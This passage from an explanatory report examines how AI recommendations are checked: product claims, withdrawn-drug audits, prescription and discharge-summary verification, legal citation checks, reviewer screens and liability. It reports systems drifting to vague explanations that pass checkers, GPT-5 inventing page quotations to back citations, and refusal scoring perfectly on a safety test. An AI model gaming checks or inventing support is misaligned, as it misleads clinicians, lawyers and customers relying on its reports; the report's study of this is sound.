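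A checker cannot correct errors in the evidence it relies on. If the supplier has listed a water-resistant jacket as "waterproof", the checker will approve the false claim and reject a correct one. If the recommender wrote its explanation from the same record, the check can only show whether the model copied the record accurately. Comparing a sample of approved claims with the manufacturer's documents or customer complaints would show how often the records are wrong.

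The quality of the evidence may also fall as the search goes on. Haque and colleagues' pipeline searches the open web when trusted sources have nothing, which may be reasonable for trivia. If a user wants a link to an official shop, though, that search would return the fraudulent sites that chatbots have recommended, and abstaining would be better.

### Delay and cost

A list of ten items with four claims each needs 40 checks. At half a second per check, they take 20 seconds if run one after another. Running them at the same time shortens the wait but costs the same. The developer can save time and money by checking prices, weights and stock with lookups and using a model only for the rest. Claims about a product are the same for every customer, so the shop can check them overnight and store the results. It then only has to check claims about the customer when a request arrives.

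Small models need much less memory than large ones and cost much less to run. KG-Guard needs about 0.7 gigabytes of memory, compared with 218 for Llama-4-Scout. Haque and colleagues cite MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model that matched GPT-4 at a four-hundredth of the cost. Even a large model can be affordable for an audit. Ravikumar paid about $12 for an LLM to check 18,833 titles against possible catalogue entries. But at that price, checking 100 million recommendations a day would cost roughly $64,000 a day.

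Ravikumar's judge processed items in batches and returned no verdict for about 1% of them, which the software counted as invented. A live system also needs a rule for missing verdicts. A bookshop could show the item without its explanation, but a pharmacy should withhold the item.

Chat assistants usually display words as they generate them, so a false claim may be on the screen before the check is complete. The system can instead show the item's name and price from the catalogue immediately and hold the explanation until it passes the check.

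### Explanations too vague to fail

"A great jacket that you'll love" contains almost nothing to check, so it will pass most checkers. Revision can lead a system to produce more sentences like this. Suppose a draft makes four claims and the evidence supports three. If the system keeps only the claim it rates most likely to be true, the share of supported claims rises from 75% to 100%, but the customer gets one useful fact instead of three. Fine-tuning a model on the checker's verdicts may train it to make fewer claims from the start.

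Xie and colleagues therefore measured how informative the explanations were and, separately, whether reviews supported them. They looked at words, sentences and the whole set of explanations, where repetition shows up. A shop could count the supported, specific claims in each explanation and track how often the same sentence appears for different products. It could also require each explanation to include at least one supported fact relevant to the customer's request, such as the jacket's weight for someone who asked for a light one. If an explanation has none, the system can show only the jacket and its specifications.

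## Review of medical and legal recommendations before anyone acts on them

A recommended drug can exist and suit the patient's condition but still be dangerous because regulators have withdrawn it. Similarly, a court decision loses its value when a later court overrules it. Checking names against a catalogue reveals these problems only if the catalogue records each item's current status. A clinician or lawyer normally has to approve the recommendation too, so the check has to give them information they can use to judge it.

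### Auditing for withdrawn drugs

For *Trust but Verify* (2026), Osama, Amjad and colleagues wrote 103 multiple-choice questions about treatment. The expected answer to each was a drug that regulators had withdrawn, banned or given a boxed warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label. One example is rofecoxib, a painkiller that left the market in 2004 because of cardiovascular risks.

In their system, one language model plays five roles:

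1. The *router* decides whether a request is medical.
2. The *general chat* role answers requests that are not.
3. The *clinical* role chooses a treatment for those that are.
4. The *extractor* picks out the drug and the condition from the clinical role's answer.
5. The *auditor* searches the web for regulators' notices and labels the drug safe or unsafe.

If the auditor labels the drug unsafe, the clinical role tries again without it, up to three times. If no safe option remains, the system makes no recommendation. The table compares each model's results with and without the audit.

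| Model | Answers counted as unsafe | Chose the flagged drug |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.2% → 40.8% | 76.7% → 31.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.3% → 35.9% | 79.6% → 28.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 99.0% → 37.9% | 97.1% → 34.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.1% → 38.8% | 92.2% → 31.1% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 99.0% → 35.9% | 84.5% → 26.2% |

Osama and colleagues report that unsafe answers fell by about 53%, but this matches only the smallest drop, 53.4 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B. The average drop is 58 percentage points, or about 61% of the original rate.

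The "unsafe" figures appear to include every answer that was not a refusal. Without the audit, GPT-OSS-120B chose the flagged drug for 79 of the 103 questions, yet 97 of its answers counted as unsafe. The other 18 may include safe alternatives, which the clinical role should look for when it tries again. The last column is therefore the better guide, which shows that the models still chose the flagged drug for 26% to 34% of the questions.

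A system that refused every question would get a perfect score on this test. The researchers would have needed a second set of questions with safe answers to detect needless refusals. Refusal isn't always right even for the existing questions, because doctors still prescribe many drugs with boxed warnings. Warfarin, for example, carries one about bleeding but prevents strokes. The results don't separate these drugs from the withdrawn ones.

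Another weakness of the audit is that the auditor labels a drug safe when it finds no withdrawal notice, so a failed search looks the same as a clean record. The questions came from DrugBank, a database that tracks withdrawals, so a plain lookup there might have caught most of the withdrawn drugs. The paper doesn't include a comparison with such a lookup.

A drug's status can also depend on its form. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with web access, recommended oral bromfenac, although only the eye drops remain in use. The extractor passes on the drug and the condition but not the form, so the auditor could make the same mistake. In another trial, GPT-5.3 chose rofecoxib even though its own search results mentioned the withdrawal. Osama and colleagues tested such commercial models on too few questions to estimate an error rate.

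### Checking a prescription against two databases

*A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PharmGraph-Auditor, a system built to help hospital pharmacists find drugs and doses that are wrong for a particular patient. It splits drug knowledge between two databases. A relational database, which consists of tables, holds rules with numbers and conditions, such as a lower dose for patients over 65 with poor kidney function. A knowledge graph holds connections, such as which drugs interact and which ingredients belong to a class that the patient is allergic to. Both databases use the same identifier for each drug and store each fact with the passage it came from.

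Zhu and colleagues give the example of a 59-year-old woman with breast cancer and tuberculosis. Her prescription lists the cancer drug abemaciclib and the antibiotic rifampin. The system checks the prescription in four steps.

1. A language model divides the audit into tasks, such as checking doses and interactions.
2. Fixed rules turn each task into a query to the right database. The language model doesn't write the queries, so it can't invent a field that the database lacks.
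3. For doses, the software picks the rule that fits the patient most closely. If none fits exactly, it falls back on a more general rule and finally on the standard adult dose.
4. A language model writes a report with the source passages, and lists any patient information that is missing.

For this patient, the graph should reveal that rifampin speeds up the breakdown of abemaciclib, so the usual dose may not work.

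The fallback in step 3 can hide a gap in the database. When the researchers used language models to extract facts from 100 drug documents, their method missed about 15% of the facts that an expert had found. If the missing fact is a lower dose for patients with kidney failure, the software will select a more general rule. The report won't show this problem, because it lists missing patient data but can't list rules that the database never contained.

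Zhu and colleagues tested the system on records and prescriptions from 100 hospital patients, which contained 37 problems. The table shows their percentages converted into counts.

| Reviewer | Problems found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Senior pharmacist, from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Hospital's existing rule-based software | 25 | 23 |
| PharmGraph-Auditor | 26 | 9 |

PharmGraph-Auditor found only one more problem than the hospital's old software, so its main advantage was fewer false alarms. The two systems missed different problems. The old software found none of those involving special groups such as frail patients, because the relevant details were often in free-text notes. PharmGraph-Auditor raised false alarms about saline used to flush drips, because the package insert doesn't list that use.

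The same pharmacist produced the answer key in a second review with the help of PharmGraph-Auditor's own databases, so any problem the databases didn't cover could easily be missing from the key too. It is also unsurprising that the pharmacist raised no false alarms, since one person wrote both sets of answers. Still, the rise from 17 problems to 37 suggests that looking up the relevant facts helps an experienced pharmacist a great deal, although some of the increase may come from looking twice.

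In another test, the system found 95% of more than 1,000 artificial errors, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had written to contradict package inserts. It found only 70% of the real problems, so a hospital shouldn't rely on tests with artificial errors alone when deciding whether to use such a tool.

### Checking claims about the patient

*CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) checks statements in hospital discharge summaries, such as "no history of diabetes", against the patient's own record. A recommender could use the same method to check the reasons it gives.

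The software builds a knowledge graph for each patient from diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and other records. For each sentence in the summary, it retrieves the relevant part of the graph, and a language model grades the sentence as explicitly supported, indirectly supported, unsupported or contradicted. For example, a sentence that gives an aspirin dose of 325 mg is contradicted if the record lists 81 mg, while one that mentions an appendectomy found nowhere in the record is unsupported.

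Ye and colleagues inserted errors into summaries for 50 patients. Their fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model found 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of the contradictions it flagged were real. It did much worse by type of error, with F1 scores of 0.59 for medication errors, 0.15 for reversed negations and 0.11 for invented facts. These scores probably also depend on whether the model named the right type, so they may understate how many errors it noticed.

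Invented facts may be the most common error in practice. When CuraView checked 25 summaries written by the medical model Meditron-7B, it flagged 45 of 154 sentences, 38 of them as invented facts. No doctor confirmed these flags, and some may be false alarms. In the main test, CuraView wrongly flagged a sentence about intravenous fluids because the record only implied that the patient had received them.

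Ye and colleagues suggest that staff review contradictions immediately and put unsupported statements in a slower queue, which is where most of the flags from the Meditron summaries would go. But an invented statement that a patient has taken penicillin safely before could do as much harm as a wrong dose. It would be safer to prioritize claims by the harm they could cause if false.

### Drug advice with its sources attached

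Reviewers can work faster if the advice already includes its evidence. *A collaborative large language model for drug analysis* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes DrugGPT, which is designed to do this with three language models. The first identifies the symptoms, diseases and drugs in a question. The second retrieves facts about them from a knowledge graph built from the website of Britain's National Health Service, Drugs.com and the medical research database PubMed. The third has instructions to answer only from those facts and to cite their sources.

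When asked whether two drugs interact, DrugGPT was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 62.8% for GPT-4 and 68.1% for Claude 3 Opus. But the researchers used Drugs.com's interaction checker to confirm which pairs do not interact, and DrugGPT draws on the same website, while the other models had no database. The comparison therefore shows the value of looking up the answer, but gives little evidence about whether the answer is right when Drugs.com is wrong.

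Recommending a drug was much harder. On real conversations between patients and doctors, 48.3% of DrugGPT's recommendations matched the doctor's choice, and they covered 35.3% of the drugs the doctors had recommended. The corresponding figures for Claude 3 Opus were 24.4% and 17.2%. Some of the mismatches may be acceptable alternatives, since several drugs can suit one patient.

Two medical experts also compared discharge instructions without knowing which model had written them. They preferred DrugGPT's instructions in 68% of cases and GPT-4's in 18%. The gap was narrower on factual accuracy, at 47% to 33%. All the models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, and current models with access to the same sources might do as well as DrugGPT.

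### Four checks for a legal citation

A lawyer who receives a citation from an AI tool can check it in a fixed order:

1. Confirm that the case exists and that its name matches the reference.
2. Open the decision at the cited page and read the passage, including any quoted words.
3. Decide whether the passage supports the claim, and whether it is the court's own view or one side's argument.
4. Confirm that the decision is still good law, meaning that no later court or statute has overturned it on this point.

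Researchers have tried to automate each step of checking a legal citation. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted errors into excerpts from US appeal briefs and gave models tools to search for the cases. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave 14 model configurations the cited page and asked whether the page supported the claim. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, had four models classify how a later decision treated an earlier one.

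| Step | Error or task tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Invented cases and mismatched names | All but one of the models found more than 80% |
| Passage | Altered quotations and wrong page numbers | GPT-5 found 95% of the altered quotations but 53% of the wrong pages |
| Support | A different page of the right case | Models caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs |
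| Good law | Five broad kinds of later treatment | The best model classified 79% correctly |

Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary of the study by Liu and colleagues, notes that a database lookup can settle the first step. But the database has to be complete. In the test, 132 genuine citations were missing from CourtListener, a free collection of US court decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A tool should therefore mark a missing case as unconfirmed. Commercial databases have fewer gaps but charge for access. Canada has a free database with generally complete coverage since 2001, which makes this step far easier there.

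The tools also produce many false alarms. GPT-5 found 84% of the inserted errors, but only 41% of its flags were correct. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the coding tool Claude Code, found 63%, and 76% of its flags were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the dataset contained an error. A carefully prepared brief would have a much lower error rate, so a much smaller share of the flags would be correct.

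A model's explanation can mislead a lawyer most at the third step. In one of Verma's examples, the cited page discussed competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted it as support for a rule about reading statements in context, and invented a passage that it attributed to the page. About two thirds of the wrong approvals Verma examined included a similar invention.

A simple text search would catch many of these errors, because when GPT-5 wrongly accepted a citation with a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time. Asking GPT-5 to check the page more strictly raised its catch rate on court opinions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 11.6% to 16.9%. The true catch rates may be slightly higher, because some of the substituted pages may support the claim by chance.

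For the last step, lawyers mostly rely on commercial citators, services that track how later courts have treated each decision. Demir and Canbaz note that these make mistakes too. Their best model missed nine of the 30 cases in which a court had later invalidated a decision or recognised that it was no longer valid, even though the researchers had already picked out the relevant paragraphs. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a research tool whose developers decided against searching all case law, partly because they couldn't reliably tell which decisions were still good law.

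An incomplete record can make a checker worse. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with internet technical standards, which newer documents often replace. They asked models whether an answer cited an outdated standard, and supplied summaries of both the old standard and the new one. They then deleted the replacement from a record and also gave the models a line from that record, which made the old standard appear to be in force. The table shows how many of 24 outdated citations each model caught.

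| Model | Summaries only | With the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Changing the line to the accurate "no replacement recorded" did not help. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms. Shah and colleagues didn't test court decisions, but a legal tool could easily fail in the same way if it treats a missing warning as proof that a decision is still good law. So could the drug auditor, which treats a missing withdrawal notice as proof of safety.

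### What the reviewer should see

A human reviewer is a weak safeguard if they tend to accept what the system recommends, and the Kenyan clinical officers often let harmful advice stand. In law, Verma warns that a confident but invented explanation could persuade lawyers, though this was not tested on any. None of these studies compares different screen designs for reviewers, so advice on how to design them is mostly inference.

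The inference that reviewers should see source passages is fairly strong. The pharmacist found far more problems when given retrieved facts than when working from memory, and GPT-5's descriptions of what a page contained were often false. The screen should therefore show the original passage next to each claim and clearly mark any explanation written by a model. It should also show when the source was last updated and what it doesn't cover.

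Each claim also needs a label more detailed than pass or fail. *L-MARS* (2025), a legal question-answering system, distinguishes claims that the cited source supports fully, partly or not at all from those whose source is missing or unreachable. It also tells the checker not to look for support elsewhere when the cited web address is invented. This is useful because a false citation is a reason to doubt the rest of the answer, even when the claim is true.

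A clinic or law firm can measure how often its reviewers miss errors by adding known errors to a sample of recommendations and removing those errors before anyone acts. If reviewers miss 10 of 50 added errors, the estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 33%. The miss rate helps estimate the chance that an error gets past everyone, which the clinic or firm needs to set a tolerable error rate.

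Some cases should go to a specialist:

- The record contradicts a claim about an allergy, a dose or a legal deadline.
- Missing information, such as kidney function, could change the recommendation.
- Nobody can confirm that the drug is still approved or the decision is still good law.
- The reviewer disagrees with the system and a mistake would be hard to reverse.

Sending every flag to specialists would waste their time, since nearly half of the alerts from the hospital's old software were false. If someone uses the system alone, it should refer them to a pharmacist or a legal aid service before they change a dose or let a deadline pass.

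### Who answers for an error

In US federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone who presents a document to the court, whether a lawyer or someone representing themselves, to make a reasonable inquiry first. By presenting the document, they certify that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports its legal claims. The rule makes no exception for text written by software. If a lawyer breaks it, the firm normally shares responsibility. State courts have their own rules, and the Delaware court in the Leiske case penalised the lawyer but not the firm. Verma adds that the American Bar Association's Model Rules 1.1 and 3.3, on competence and honesty towards the court, require lawyers to verify that their citations support their claims.

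Recent opinions suggest that judges expect lawyers to do more than search for invented cases. EDRM's *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (2026) quotes a federal appeals court's reminder to lawyers, in the March opinion in *Dec v. Mullin*, that checking citations is easier than ever. A month later, in *Williams v. Honl*, the Oregon Court of Appeals called such checks important but noted that they don't require a law degree. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recommends a federal order from May, in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense*, for more on a lawyer's responsibility for invented authorities.

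Opposing lawyers also have a reason to check citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court penalised a lawyer for invented citations but declined to make him compensate his opponents, partly because they hadn't alerted the court to the fabrications.

Companies can't shift the blame to their software either. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable in 2024 and rejected its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

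Medical-device law mainly determines what a manufacturer must do before selling a product. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, some software that makes recommendations to health professionals is not a medical device. To be exempt, the software must let them independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. A tool that shows a recommendation without its basis would be unlikely to meet this condition, and the exemption doesn't cover advice given directly to patients. If the software is a device, the manufacturer must meet the Food and Drug Administration's requirements.

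In the United States, who must compensate an injured patient depends mostly on state law, and the clinician, the hospital or the manufacturer may be liable. In the European Union, Directive 2024/2853 treats software as a product, so patients injured by defective software can claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies only to products that reach the market after that date.
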